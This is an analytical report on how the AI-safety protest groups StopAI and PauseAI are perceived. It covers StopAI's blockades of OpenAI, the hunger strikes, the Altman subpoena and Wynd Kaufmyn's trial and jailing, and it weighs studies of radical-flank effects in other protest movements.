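### Can outsiders tell them apart?

Casual readers have little chance of telling the groups apart. In its report on the threat to OpenAI, WIRED mentioned "Stop AI, No AGI, and Pause AI" in one sentence about demonstrations. In the next, it reported that police had arrested protesters for locking OpenAI's doors, but it didn't name their group. Someone who read only that far could easily have blamed PauseAI. In City Journal, a commentator on the same episode wrote of "StopAI, and the broader fringes of the anti-AI movement" without specifying who else belonged to those fringes.

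Their shared history makes the confusion harder to correct. Even Transformer's careful guide to the protest groups reported, accurately, that PauseAI had organised a protest with the man StopAI later accused of violence. PauseAI can add a note to the event page, but it can't undo the protest. PauseAI is also split internally, so even a well-informed reader has to keep track of three organisations. Someone who posted PauseAI US's statement on an effective altruism forum labelled it as coming from Elmore's "faction".

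People can also associate PauseAI with someone who has hardly any connection to it. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) responds to online commentators who had called the suspect a "PauseAI activist" because he had joined the group's public server. He had also joined StopAI's public forum, where he asked whether talking about violence would get him banned and stopped posting when told it would.

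Elmore told Goldman that this kind of confusion should fade as AI becomes a bigger national issue, and that people will find it harder to "paint [all of us] with one brush". That seems likely for congressional staff, who can meet PauseAI US's volunteers and ask them what they want, but less likely for people who already understand the difference and don't think it matters. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has long followed both groups. She accepts that Elmore never advocates violence but argues that talk of imminent extinction, from either group, can radicalise young and anxious people. PauseAI's code of conduct does not answer her objection, which is to a message that PauseAI shares with StopAI.

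Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned Goldman against lumping the groups together. He distinguished people who want to destroy technology by force from those who campaign for regulation or a pause. StopAI is committed to nonviolence but wants much more than a pause, so it doesn't fully fit either category.

Anton Leicht, a writer and researcher on AI policy, is more worried about protest movements in general. He has argued that building a popular movement exposes "reasonable AI safety organisations" to association with "perceived crackpot protesters". An organisation that took his advice would probably avoid PauseAI as well as StopAI, however carefully PauseAI checks its signs.

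## What did the blockades, hunger strikes and trial achieve?

No AI company has publicly answered StopAI's demands, and nothing suggests that a blockade or hunger strike changed what any of them built. The group had more success getting into the news, though only in bursts. Its two biggest stories were a subpoena served on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in front of a theatre audience in November 2025, and the jailing of a retired teacher in August 2026. Ten weeks earlier, only one news outlet came to the press conference that opened her trial.

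### How StopAI expected to win

StopAI claimed in a 2024 press release that a few people with barricades could "very easily" stop AGI. Remmelt Ellen, who defended the plan online, thought a few people could be a persistent nuisance to OpenAI and draw attention to it, but that stopping AI development would take many other communities working to restrict the data, labour, hardware and uses that the companies depend on.

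In a 2023 poll, 63% of Americans said regulators should actively prevent superintelligent AI. Ellen suspected that most of them didn't feel strongly about it, since answering a survey takes much less commitment than going to jail. He hoped that people who were already worried would see the arrests and realise that they could act and speak out too.

StopAI also intended the arrests to lead to a trial, where it could put its case to a jury and the press. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that the three people charged over the blockades freely admitted what they had done and said they were going to court to raise awareness. StopAI said it would be the first time in history that "a jury of normal people" had considered whether AI could wipe out humanity.

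Publicity would then have to bring in large numbers of people. On its website, which Morgan quoted, StopAI promises that nonviolent movements can win quickly "when a large enough group of people cooperate". For a specific figure, activists often cite the 3.5% rule, which comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's finding that none of the civil resistance campaigns studied had failed if at least 3.5% of the population actively took part at the peak. Extinction Rebellion, whose members have mentored StopAI, helped make the rule popular among climate activists.

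Chenoweth has since found exceptions and warned against treating the 3.5% figure as a guarantee. The campaigns in the study mostly tried to bring down a government or drive out an occupier, which is different from changing what private companies build. In the United States, 3.5% of the population is about 12 million people.

### Blocking OpenAI's doors

StopAI announced its first blockade, a sit-in at the gate of OpenAI's office on Florida Street in San Francisco, for noon on 21 October 2024. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter had volunteered to be arrested. Reichstadter later told KQED that the group blocked OpenAI's doors "from October to February". Members were already facing charges from 2024 when they returned in 2025.

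The best-documented blockade took place on 22 February 2025 at OpenAI's headquarters on Third Street. Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that the protesters would lock the company's doors, and Reichstadter ran a steel chain through the handles. He, Wynd Kaufmyn and others sat down in front of the doors. OpenAI called 911. Police told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue on the public pavement a few feet away, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. They refused to move, so officers cited them and cut the chain.

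The blockade took place on a Saturday, and KQED reported that the offices were closed, so it can hardly have delayed much research. Later coverage made it sound more disruptive. In *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, Levy (2025) reported on another local station that three members had chained themselves to the doors to stop employees from going to work.

The protest worked much better as a way to get arrested in front of the press, since a KQED reporter was there taking photographs. The protesters could have held the same signs legally a few feet away, as PauseAI does, and there would have been no trial. OpenAI did not respond when KQED asked for comment that December.

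### The hunger strikes

Reichstadter began his hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 1 September 2025. That day he gave the lobby's security guard a letter asking Dario Amodei for a meeting. According to the San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025), he demanded that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI and use its resources to help halt the global race through international negotiations. He also demanded that Amodei explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives.

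Reichstadter took only water, vitamins and electrolytes. He had also fasted for two weeks in 2022 to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency. Amodei never replied. Reichstadter gave up after 30 days because, he told Gazetteer SF in *A Stop AI activist is standing trial*, his "body was beginning to shut down". Anthropic's decision to delay training a model came more than a year later, and it is hard to credit Reichstadter with it.

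It is also unclear whether this was a StopAI protest. Reichstadter had reportedly left the group the month before. But Levy listed the fast among StopAI's actions, and Futurism credited StopAI for the picture with Wilkins's *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*. Gazetteer SF still called Reichstadter an affiliate of the group in June 2026, so he may have left its leadership but remained associated with it.

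The London fasts have a much weaker connection to StopAI. Michaël Trazzi began fasting outside Google DeepMind's offices a few days after Reichstadter started his strike, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi publicly supported Reichstadter's strike and told Transformer that Gandhi's fasts had also inspired him. The San Francisco Standard did not link Trazzi or Sheremet to StopAI.

Trazzi's demand also differed from StopAI's. He asked DeepMind to halt development if other companies did the same, which is closer to PauseAI's position than to a permanent ban. His public fast also broke no law. Counting the London fasts as StopAI's would make the group look larger than it was and attribute to it a demand it rejects.

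Trazzi stopped after about a week, when he fainted and two doctors advised him to eat. Sheremet planned to continue, and Reichstadter coached him over FaceTime on what to take.

Both strikes were aimed partly at the companies' employees. On the same call, Reichstadter told Sheremet the biblical story of Abraham, who bargained with God to spare Sodom if he could find ten righteous people there. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said. The London strike led to some conversations with researchers, a small result but more than Reichstadter got from Amodei. According to the magazine Dazed, several researchers from DeepMind and the nearby Meta offices stopped to talk, though many more looked at the floor as they walked past. One part-time researcher came out to ask about the protest because he thought the discussion was important.

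One sceptic argued at the time that a hunger strike can work either by coercing its target or by attracting attention. He thought Reichstadter had no chance of coercing Anthropic and would probably attract only people who already agreed with the protest. He was right about Anthropic but slightly too pessimistic about attention, since Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge all covered the strikes, although their readers probably follow AI more closely than most people do.

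### The Altman subpoena

StopAI's most successful stunt came in early November 2025, when an investigator working for the defence walked on stage at a San Francisco theatre and served Altman with a subpoena to testify at the blockaders' trial. Altman was appearing with Steve Kerr, the coach of the Golden State Warriors basketball team. A defence team is entitled to call witnesses, but it usually serves subpoenas less publicly. StopAI claimed credit on social media, and the story made national headlines.

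The group wanted Altman to answer questions under oath about the danger of his product. Reichstadter told KQED that Altman would have to testify that he was "consciously endangering the existence of humanity". Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw out the subpoena. On 21 November Judge Maria Evangelista left the decision to the trial judge, and the court quashed the subpoena in December. Kaufmyn said the following June that she hoped to reissue it. She needed his testimony less than it might seem, because she could already quote his public remark that the worst case for AI was "lights out for all of us".

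Reporters came to the November hearing, and Reichstadter told them on the courthouse steps that he was willing to go to jail. Kirchner did not turn up, so the judge issued a warrant for his arrest. By then he was the subject of a threat alert at OpenAI, and the alert also made national news.

The court moved the trial to 5 December and then to 29 January, and it began in June. On 4 December Reichstadter went back to OpenAI, apparently defying a court order to stay away. Police booked him into the county jail, where he was still held without bond the next day. Ellen's 2024 plan included being held in custody and then going to trial, but the trial that eventually took place was Kaufmyn's.

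### Kaufmyn's trial

Kaufmyn taught at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years and has protested against nuclear weapons and American policy in Central America. Gazetteer SF described her as the first StopAI member to stand trial in San Francisco, so no jury there had yet tried Reichstadter. He came to her press conference as a supporter, while Kirchner was still missing.

Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn with four misdemeanours over the February 2025 blockade:

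- interfering with a business
- trespassing with intent to interfere with a business
- unlawful assembly
- refusing to disperse at a riot

The riot charge sounds worse than what happened, because the California law behind it also covers people who stay at an unlawful assembly after police have told them to leave.

Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, the emergency defence that StopAI had counted on since 2024. In California, this defence also requires the defendant to show that she had no adequate legal alternative. Kaufmyn had told KQED that she believed there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years, so she could at least argue that she thought it was an emergency. It is harder to explain what harm she prevented by locking a closed office on a Saturday. It is also harder to show that she had no alternative, because PauseAI US volunteers were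 legally lobbying Congress about the same danger. StopAI would have had to argue that lobbying was too slow.

In an animal-rights trespass case, a California appeal court rejected the necessity defence but held that the defendant should have been able to argue that he honestly, if wrongly, believed necessity made his actions legal. The law firm Duane Morris described the ruling in *California Court of Appeal Rejects "Necessity Defense" in Animal Rights Trespass Case*. Trespassing with intent to interfere with a business requires a specific intent, and an honest mistake about necessity could mean that the defendant lacked it. He had also taken advice beforehand from a law professor and a former prosecutor, who told him that his plan was lawful. Kaufmyn faced the same type of trespass charge, so her beliefs could matter even if the necessity defence failed.

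It isn't clear how much of this Judge Michael Begert allowed. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and one of the best-known scientists to warn about advanced AI, testified as an expert witness. But neither Gazetteer SF nor the district attorney reported whether Begert told jurors they could acquit Kaufmyn on grounds of necessity. The Israeli news site ynet, in *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), wrote that the jury was not convinced her fears justified breaking the law. That implies jurors considered the question, but ynet was summarising other outlets' reports two months later. Russell could have testified for a narrower purpose, such as showing that her fears were sincere and had a scientific basis.

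San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins announced on 9 June that the jury had convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts. She said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end". Kaufmyn, who had expected Russell's testimony to count for more, said, "It really made me disappointed in humans." StopAI had wanted ordinary people to judge its case, and a San Francisco jury had now done so, with a leading expert on StopAI's side. But the jury had to decide whether Kaufmyn broke the law, so jurors could have convicted her even if they fully agreed with Russell.

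Mishaan said that Begert dismissed the charge of interfering with a business "because of first amendment issues", Gazetteer SF reported in *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. That would leave three convictions. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) listed only those three, but other outlets continued to include the fourth.

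On 22 June StopAI announced that Kaufmyn had received 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven because each day in custody counted as two. She also owed fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service. She had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, an order Mishaan planned to challenge. The trial did not achieve what StopAI had hoped for in 2024, which was to leave its members legally free to keep blocking AI companies' doors.

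The sentence was lighter than the 30 or so days Kaufmyn had expected, and she could have received up to a year. Even so, jail for a peaceful sit-in used to be rare in San Francisco, according to Bobbie Stein, a local defence lawyer writing in 48 Hills' *Jenkins sends a Trump-like message with bridge protester trial*. Stein described how Jenkins brought felony conspiracy charges against people who blocked the Golden Gate Bridge over Gaza in 2024. The jury deadlocked on those charges, but the judge gave the defendants 30 days for misdemeanours. Other people arrested at the same protest did community service and had their cases dismissed.

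Stein, a critic of Jenkins, was writing an opinion piece, but if she is right, StopAI got part of its publicity because it faced a tougher prosecutor. Under an earlier district attorney, Kaufmyn might have done a few weekends of community service and remained little known outside the Bay Area.

### The jailing makes the news

Kaufmyn reported to jail on 14 August 2026, the day after her 69th birthday. Before her send-off at the courthouse, she talked to reporters about going to jail (Shugerman, 2026, *At 69, she's the first person jailed for protesting AI*).

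Within a few days, news sites in Britain, Israel and the Middle East had reported the story. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) put Kaufmyn's appeal to AI executives in its headline. Khan (2026) condemned the sentence on behalf of a human rights group in *AI Safety Protester Jailed* and noted that supporters were calling her the "Rosa Parks of AI Risk".

Most of these reports called Kaufmyn the first person jailed for protesting against AI, or said she was believed to be. But Reichstadter had been in the same county's jail the previous December. Kaufmyn seems to have been the first to serve a sentence after a conviction.

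Some of the foreign coverage was thin. Al Bawaba and ynet both reproduced the same social media post and the same quotation from Kaufmyn, which suggests that they relied on a small number of original reports. Al Bawaba reported that Kaufmyn went to jail for blocking OpenAI's building, but did not explain her fear that AI might kill everyone. ynet did explain that StopAI wanted to halt the race to superintelligence, and why.

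Kaufmyn's best chance to speak for herself on American television and radio was Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*. Speaking by phone from jail, she said that AI systems would eventually take control and might kill everyone. She also blamed AI for surveillance, job losses, suicides and the killing of Palestinians in Gaza. In the clip that aired, she didn't mention a permanent ban. It was the next guest, Connor Leahy, who called for outlawing superintelligence. His group, ControlAI, briefs lawmakers and doesn't stage blockades.

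The theory that punishment brings publicity was partly right. Several StopAI members had been arrested since 2024, and Gazetteer SF described the resulting attention as "scattered". Kaufmyn's case stood out because she was 69, a retired teacher and apparently the first, so the next activist to serve a week in jail will probably get less coverage. The timing also helped, because newsrooms already had reason to be interested in AI protests. Four days earlier, police had arrested 13 students during an occupation of OpenAI's Washington office, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*.

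The trial itself was a much poorer source of publicity. Only Gazetteer SF sent a reporter to the press conference on 1 June, even though StopAI had emailed a press release and David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs the safety nonprofit Evitable, was there to speak. Kaufmyn said the court had given her only a few days' notice, and thought many people were watching the livestream. Her jailing was easier to cover because the date was set weeks in advance and the story was simple and didn't require an editor to take a position on extinction.

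### Did anyone join?

About 20 people, most of them StopAI members, came to the press conference before the trial. About 20 also came to the one after the sentencing three weeks later, so short notice cannot fully explain the low turnout. The 3.5 per cent rule, applied to San Francisco alone, would require nearly 30,000 participants. Gazetteer SF concluded that StopAI had struggled to gain support in the city despite growing anger about data centres and AI's risks.

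People were willing to join other protests against AI. In early 2026, hundreds marched outside the offices of DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. They did not have to risk arrest, which probably made taking part easier.

The people who came to StopAI's cause seem to have done so more through personal contact than through the news. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist who sat with Reichstadter during his fast and considered starting her own, had met him at a protest against the Trump administration's immigration policies. Kaufmyn had also met StopAI's founders at a protest about something else. Both women were already experienced activists, whereas Ellen's theory was about people who had only answered a poll and needed to see an arrest before doing more. A few such people may have joined after Kaufmyn went to jail, but too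 few to fill the steps of City Hall in June.

By then StopAI had started to turn from AI executives to legislators because, Kaufmyn said, "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". She hoped to persuade all of San Francisco's supervisors, starting with their president, Rafael Mandelman, who had once come to her divorce party. A city board cannot ban AGI across the country or the world, but StopAI's members can lobby politicians without getting arrested, as PauseAI US's volunteers have done all along.

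## What do studies of other movements predict for this pair?

The best experiments predict a small gain for PauseAI among people who know about both groups and can tell them apart, but anything from no effect to a loss among people who have only heard about a blockade. No published experiment on radical flanks seems to have used AI groups. These predictions come from studies of campaigns about meat, fracking, oil and home insulation, and some of them apply poorly to PauseAI and StopAI.

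### Radical methods or radical demands?

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, came closest to isolating a flank effect. They recruited 1,116 people for an experiment about animal rights and 1,656 for one about climate change. Each participant read about two campaign groups. The researchers varied the first group's methods and demands separately, so a peaceful group could have extreme demands. They kept the description of the second, moderate group the same, so any difference in its ratings had to come from the description of the first.

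In the animal-rights experiment, the first group wanted either kinder factory farms or an end to all use of animals for food. In the peaceful version, it held marches and teach-ins. In the radical version, it blocked traffic, kept people out of meat companies' offices and threw blood and entrails over delivery trucks, and some of its activists advocated violence. In the climate experiment, the radicals damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at the employees' cars, while the moderate groups lobbied or held peaceful demonstrations.

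Radical methods raised average support for the moderates in both experiments, from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal-rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale in the climate one. Both gains are about 0.14 in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of people's answers. A d of 0.2 counts as small. If one person were picked at random from each condition, the one who read about radical methods would support the moderates more about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the radicals made no difference.

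In the climate experiment, radical demands had no detectable effect on how people saw the moderates. In the animal-rights experiment, they made people identify slightly more with the moderates but not support them more. Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders pay more attention to what a group does than to what it says it wants, because groups can word their aims to look good.

The results fit the idea of contrast. People who had read about radical methods saw the moderates as less radical, identified with them more and supported them more. The researchers measured these perceptions and feelings rather than manipulating them, so some people may have identified with the moderates because they already supported them. There was also a trace of taint, because radical methods had a negative direct effect on support once the researchers accounted for how popular the moderates seemed to participants.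 Contrast outweighed taint here, but it might not with a different audience.

PauseAI could therefore benefit from StopAI's blockades even if nobody notices that one group wants a pause and the other a permanent ban. Advocates of testing and transparency laws should benefit too. The experiments apply somewhat better to them, because the moderates in both experiments asked for modest things, such as public education about the climate, and did not want to halt an industry.

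If demands really don't matter, PauseAI should have little effect on those advocates, because its demand is radical but its methods are lawful. There is some evidence that demands do matter. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2019 study by Schifeling and Hoffman, which found that a radical campaign pressing investors to sell their fossil fuel shares had a good influence on how the media framed the climate debate. The campaign was radical mainly in what it asked for. Demands may matter more to journalists and politicians, who follow an issue for years, than to people answering a survey.

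StopAI is radical in both its methods and its demands, and in these experiments moderates gained less support when a group combined the two. When the first animal-rights group had a mild demand, radical methods raised support for the moderates from 4.90 to 5.32. When it wanted to abolish animal farming, they raised support only from 5.12 to 5.17. The climate experiment showed the same pattern more weakly, with a gain of 5.1 points when the demand was mild and 2.6 when it was extreme. The difference between the gains was not statistically significant in either experiment, so the pattern may be due to chance.

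In these experiments, participants who didn't read about radical methods read about a peaceful group instead. Applied to StopAI, the results therefore estimate what would change if it had obeyed the law, not what would have happened if nobody had founded it.

### When the two groups used to be one

Dasch and colleagues tested flanks that were openly violent. In one study, 485 people in Britain read an invented news article about two groups protesting against a university's decision to cut back on sustainable catering. In one version, both groups were peaceful. In another, the first group was still peaceful, but members of the second harassed people who wouldn't sign their petition, and their demonstration injured a security guard. Support for the first group, measured with questions such as whether participants would join its protests, averaged 3.36 on a seven-point scale when both groups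 were peaceful and 4.12 when the second was violent. This effect (d = 0.50) is more than three times as large as the one Simpson and colleagues found.

Their American study, with 455 people, describes a situation much closer to that of PauseAI and StopAI. Participants read an article about a campaign to ban fracking that had split in two over tactics, with one of the resulting groups called Stop Fracking. When Stop Fracking's members rioted, vandalised the mayor's house and wrecked company property, support for the peaceful group rose only from 3.56 to 3.83, which could easily have been chance. That difference is a d of 0.16, almost exactly the size of the effect in the earlier experiments, but the 305 people in the comparison were too few to detect it reliably, so the result is inconclusive.

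People supported the rioters less when the other group was peaceful (a score of 1.91) than when it was also violent (2.70). If the same holds for AI, StopAI loses more support from being compared with PauseAI than PauseAI gains.

The peaceful group made a statistically significant gain of about half a point among people who were already worried about the environment, and no gain among people who weren't. The difference between the two audiences was not itself significant. PauseAI might likewise gain mostly among people who already worry about AI, which would help it recruit members but do little to win over a sceptical public.

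Dasch and colleagues suggest the split may be one reason the moderates gained less in the American study. They didn't test this, and their two studies also differed in country, cause and severity of violence. If they are right, this is bad news for PauseAI, which once advertised a protest with StopAI's future co-founder.

The large British effect has not held up well. Kane's *Replication of The Radical Flank* (December 2025) reran the catering study with 127 Americans and found a d of 0.03. These participants were less conservative than the original ones, and some may not have read carefully, since most ticked only one answer on comprehension checks that had two correct ones. With so few people, the margin of error is about 0.35 either way. The result therefore counts against an effect of 0.50 but not against one of 0.14, which makes 0.14 the better guide.

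Even that figure comes from a study of tactics much more extreme than StopAI's nonviolent blockades. Milder tactics should create less contrast between the two groups, though they also give people less to hold against PauseAI.

### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

Experiments in which people read about two groups can't show whether anyone compares those groups in ordinary life. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, looked for a flank effect during a real campaign. For a week in November 2022, activists from Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted an end to new oil and gas projects, climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, to stop traffic. Social Change Lab, which ran the study, had the pollster YouGov survey people just before the protests and question 1,415 of them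 again just afterwards.

Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) gives a bigger rise, from 50.4% to 53.7%, but Social Change Lab's own report shows that those figures come from a single survey question about the group's goals. The fund pays for disruptive climate protest, so it has a reason to prefer the larger rise.

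A rise in support alone proves little, because the COP27 climate summit was in the news for every respondent at the same time as the protests. The stronger evidence is that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, while their support for climate policies did not rise in the same way. If the summit had caused the whole pattern, support for those policies should have risen too.

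The link is weak, though. Each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support, and average awareness rose by only 0.21 points. If both figures use the same scales, awareness of Just Stop Oil accounts for about a third of the small average rise in support, and the rest came from the summit or something else. The study is also not fully independent. Brent Simpson worked on both it and the earlier experiments, and Social Change Lab had already done polling for Just Stop Oil.

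PauseAI is in a much weaker position than Friends of the Earth was. Friends of the Earth had campaigned in Britain for about 50 years, and half the public already supported it. About 87% of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil before the week began. Neither PauseAI nor StopAI is widely known, and people can't shift their sympathy to a group they haven't heard of. The questionnaire, *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions*, also introduced respondents to both Friends of the Earth and Just Stop Oil, which Social Change Lab acknowledges may have sharpened the contrast between them. It thinks the effect probably works best in large movements, where people can easily tell radicals from moderates.

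Increased awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with slightly lower support for climate policies, although this could well be chance. There were also signs that people who disliked Friends of the Earth became less supportive of climate policies, while its admirers became more supportive. If a radical group makes a moderate AI group more popular without increasing support for its policies, that would do little to help a campaigner who needs votes for ordinary AI regulation, such as a testing law.

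### When people see only one group

Many people who read about StopAI's blockades will have seen no mention of PauseAI, or will have seen the two named in the same sentence. For them, the more relevant work is by Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), two of whom also ran the 2022 flank experiments. They counted a protest as extreme if people saw it as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. In six experiments, on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and protests against Donald Trump, people identified less with a movement when its activists protested in extreme ways, as Stanford Graduate School of Business reported. Support for the movement and its central cause also fell, largely regardless of people's politics.

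An earlier version of the work, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, classed inflammatory rhetoric as extreme, alongside blocking traffic and damaging property. By that standard, calling a conference speaker a murderer could reduce support for the movement even when StopAI isn't blocking anything.

These results are consistent with the flank experiments. People who read about only one group judge the movement by it, but if they then read about a calmer group, they compare it with the first. So a blockade may hurt or help PauseAI depending on whether the reporter gives PauseAI a separate paragraph.

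In *Do Words Matter*, Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026) used real money to test how a single news report about protesters affects support for their cause. They had 1,907 people in Britain earn up to £2 by counting zeros in grids, then read a short news story about either moderate or radical climate protesters. Participants could give some of their earnings to a climate charity. Those who read about the radicals rated the protesters much less acceptable (42 out of 100, compared with 58 for the moderates) but gave almost the same share of their earnings (20.9%, compared with 22.1%). The charity had no part in the protest, so the donations reflect support for the cause, not for a moderate group. Still, people can evidently dislike protesters without withdrawing support from their cause.

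Climate researchers disagree about how far the dislike spreads. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement and Climate Mitigation Policies* reports the worst result for radicals. This preregistered experiment on a representative sample of 8,001 French people tested a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure. Extreme protest reduced support for the group, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and more extreme protests caused larger losses. The researchers also looked for a gain in support for a more moderate group and found none. Of the four protests, the office occupation is the closest to what StopAI did.

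Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk*, found less damage in Germany. Their 1,698 participants read about climate activists who either demonstrated in a park beside the transport ministry or blocked the street next to it. The blockade cut support for the protesters' actions from 8.0 to 5.9 on an 11-point scale. It did not change support for their demands, or how people felt about Fridays for Future, the more moderate school-strike movement. The sample, recruited through social media and email lists, leaned left, but the pattern was much the same among right-leaning voters and regular drivers.

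In the study's attention checks, 23% of the people who had read about the demonstration in the park said that the activists had blocked a street. German newspapers had by then run many stories about activists gluing themselves to roads, and some participants seem to have assumed that this protest was similar. This should worry PauseAI, because if StopAI ever became as famous as those activists, some people would remember a lawful PauseAI march as a blockade.

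Jarren Nylund and colleagues got the most encouraging result, according to Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). They had 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain read about either a rally with placards or a blockade with spray paint. Both samples thought the blockaders were more immoral than the people at the rally and supported them less. But the British participants, whom the researchers questioned in more detail, became more concerned about climate change and more willing to act on it after reading about the blockade. It made no difference whether the activists had targeted a fossil fuel company's headquarters or ordinary shops.

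Nylund suggests that climate change is now so widely accepted that people can separate the cause from the protesters. If so, AI campaigners can't rely on people doing the same for them, because far fewer people have a settled view about superintelligence. But the French losses also involved climate, so a familiar cause isn't always protected. The best guess seems to be that support for mainstream AI regulation would barely change, with a loss more likely than a gain.

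Most of this research doesn't cover hunger strikes. A fast harms only the person fasting and disrupts no one else, so it doesn't fit Feinberg's definition of extreme protest. Joly and colleagues cite a 2019 laboratory study by Arves, Cunningham and McCulloch, in which people thought better of rebel groups after reading that they used hunger strikes or demonstrations. Blockades and sit-ins made no significant difference. Rebel groups differ greatly from one man outside Anthropic's office, but the result suggests that fasting is less likely than chaining doors to put people off. Fasting also offers less contrast, because PauseAI doesn't look better by comparison with someone the public thinks well of.

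### Unfamiliar causes

Academics who study protest think disruption works much better for some causes than others. Social Change Lab surveyed 120 of them, and 69% said it could be effective for an issue with high public awareness and support, such as climate change. On animal advocacy, which has less of both, they split 48% to 42%. Only 30% thought disruption effective for issues with low public support, according to Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals*, which cites the same survey.

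AI doesn't fit neatly into either category. Majorities tell pollsters they want it regulated, but few people had strong feelings about superintelligence when StopAI first blocked OpenAI's gate in October 2024. By autumn 2026, with AI agents breaking into companies and a bill in the Senate to ban superintelligence, the issue looked more like climate change. The same blockade might do more good now than in 2024.

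The academics also thought protests worked better when they directly targeted the institutions causing harm, which favours StopAI protesting at OpenAI's doors rather than on a motorway. Nylund's participants made no such distinction, but they were rating activists, whereas the academics were judging overall results, including policy. The academics named infighting as the most common internal reason that movements fail, and StopAI's heckling of Yoshua Bengio is a fair example of it.

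The survey only measures expert opinion, and 45% of the same academics agreed that disruptive climate protests cause a backfire effect. Social Change Lab thinks they had different tactics in mind for different questions. To find respondents, it listed about 100 experts whose work it rated highly or who edited leading journals, and asked those who replied to pass the survey on. Academics who study protest for a living may well overrate what it can do.

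Animal-rights campaigns provide some direct evidence about a less popular cause. In 2023, the group Animal Rising disrupted the Grand National, Britain's best-known horse race. Immediately afterwards, people who knew about the protest had more negative attitudes towards animals. Six months later that link had disappeared, and donations and sign-ups to Animal Rising had risen sharply. The race's organisers changed several rules the following year. If public reactions to AI protests follow the same pattern, a poll taken the week after a blockade would exaggerate the lasting harm.

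Animal Charity Evaluators also describe an experiment in Britain and Australia in which reading about a vegan protest made people think worse of vegans and defend eating meat more. This happened whether or not the protest was disruptive, because people disliked the message. PauseAI could face the same problem with people who use chatbots every day and don't want to hear that the next one should never be built. StopAI would then get the blame for a backlash that PauseAI had caused by itself.

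### Insulate Britain

In 2021 activists from Insulate Britain sat down on motorways to demand that the government insulate homes. Drivers were furious, and the group eventually declared that its direct action had failed. But Social Change Lab credits the protests with greatly raising the profile of home insulation, and Cathy Rogers told Transformer that more moderate groups working on the issue then won policy changes. Several people who worked on insulation told researchers that the attention had helped them.

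Insulate Britain could have helped even if nobody compared it with other groups, by making insulation a subject that ministers and journalists had to discuss. Moderates with a policy ready could then have proposed it.

This is probably the most hopeful precedent for mainstream AI regulation, but it suits PauseAI less well. A state legislator who feels pressure to do something about AI can vote for a testing law but cannot sign the international treaty PauseAI wants.

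The comparison has a serious weakness. Insulate Britain used radical methods for a mild demand, a combination that no prominent AI group has tried. The drivers it blocked could tell from its name what moderates wanted too. StopAI's name doesn't suggest moderate demands such as incident reporting, so attention to its blockades is less likely to become attention to a bill. StopAI also got far less attention, since it blocked one company's offices rather than a motorway.

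The evidence for Insulate Britain's success is also fairly weak. It relies heavily on the recollections of people in the field, and gas prices soared in Britain that winter, which gave everyone another reason to care about insulation. Social Change Lab estimated that the campaign saved between 0.25 and 1.26 tonnes of carbon dioxide per pound spent, close to the range for a highly rated climate charity. That estimate depends on how much of the policy change was due to the protests, which nobody knows.

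### How well the studies fit

Even if contrast works as it did in the experiments, its effect on public opinion would be tiny while so few people know both groups. Suppose one American in twenty knew both, and StopAI raised their support for PauseAI by four points out of 100. Average national support would rise by 0.2 points, which no ordinary poll could detect.

PauseAI has repeatedly disowned StopAI, which gives it an advantage over the moderate groups in the experiments. Those groups never publicly distanced themselves from the radicals, and Simpson and colleagues think that doing so could have strengthened the contrast between the two. But the researchers also warn that opponents can shrink or even reverse the benefit to moderates by persuading the public that the two groups are one, and PauseAI and StopAI's similar names make that easier.

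| Condition | In the studies | PauseAI and StopAI | Likely effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of both groups | Experimenters described both; most Britons had heard of Just Stop Oil | Neither is a household name | Much smaller gain for PauseAI |
| Time between hearing of each | Minutes, in the flank experiments | Weeks or months, or one sentence naming both | More room for taint |
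| Radicals' methods | Property damage, riots, harassment, blocked motorways | Chained office doors, sit-ins, a fast | Less contrast and less taint |
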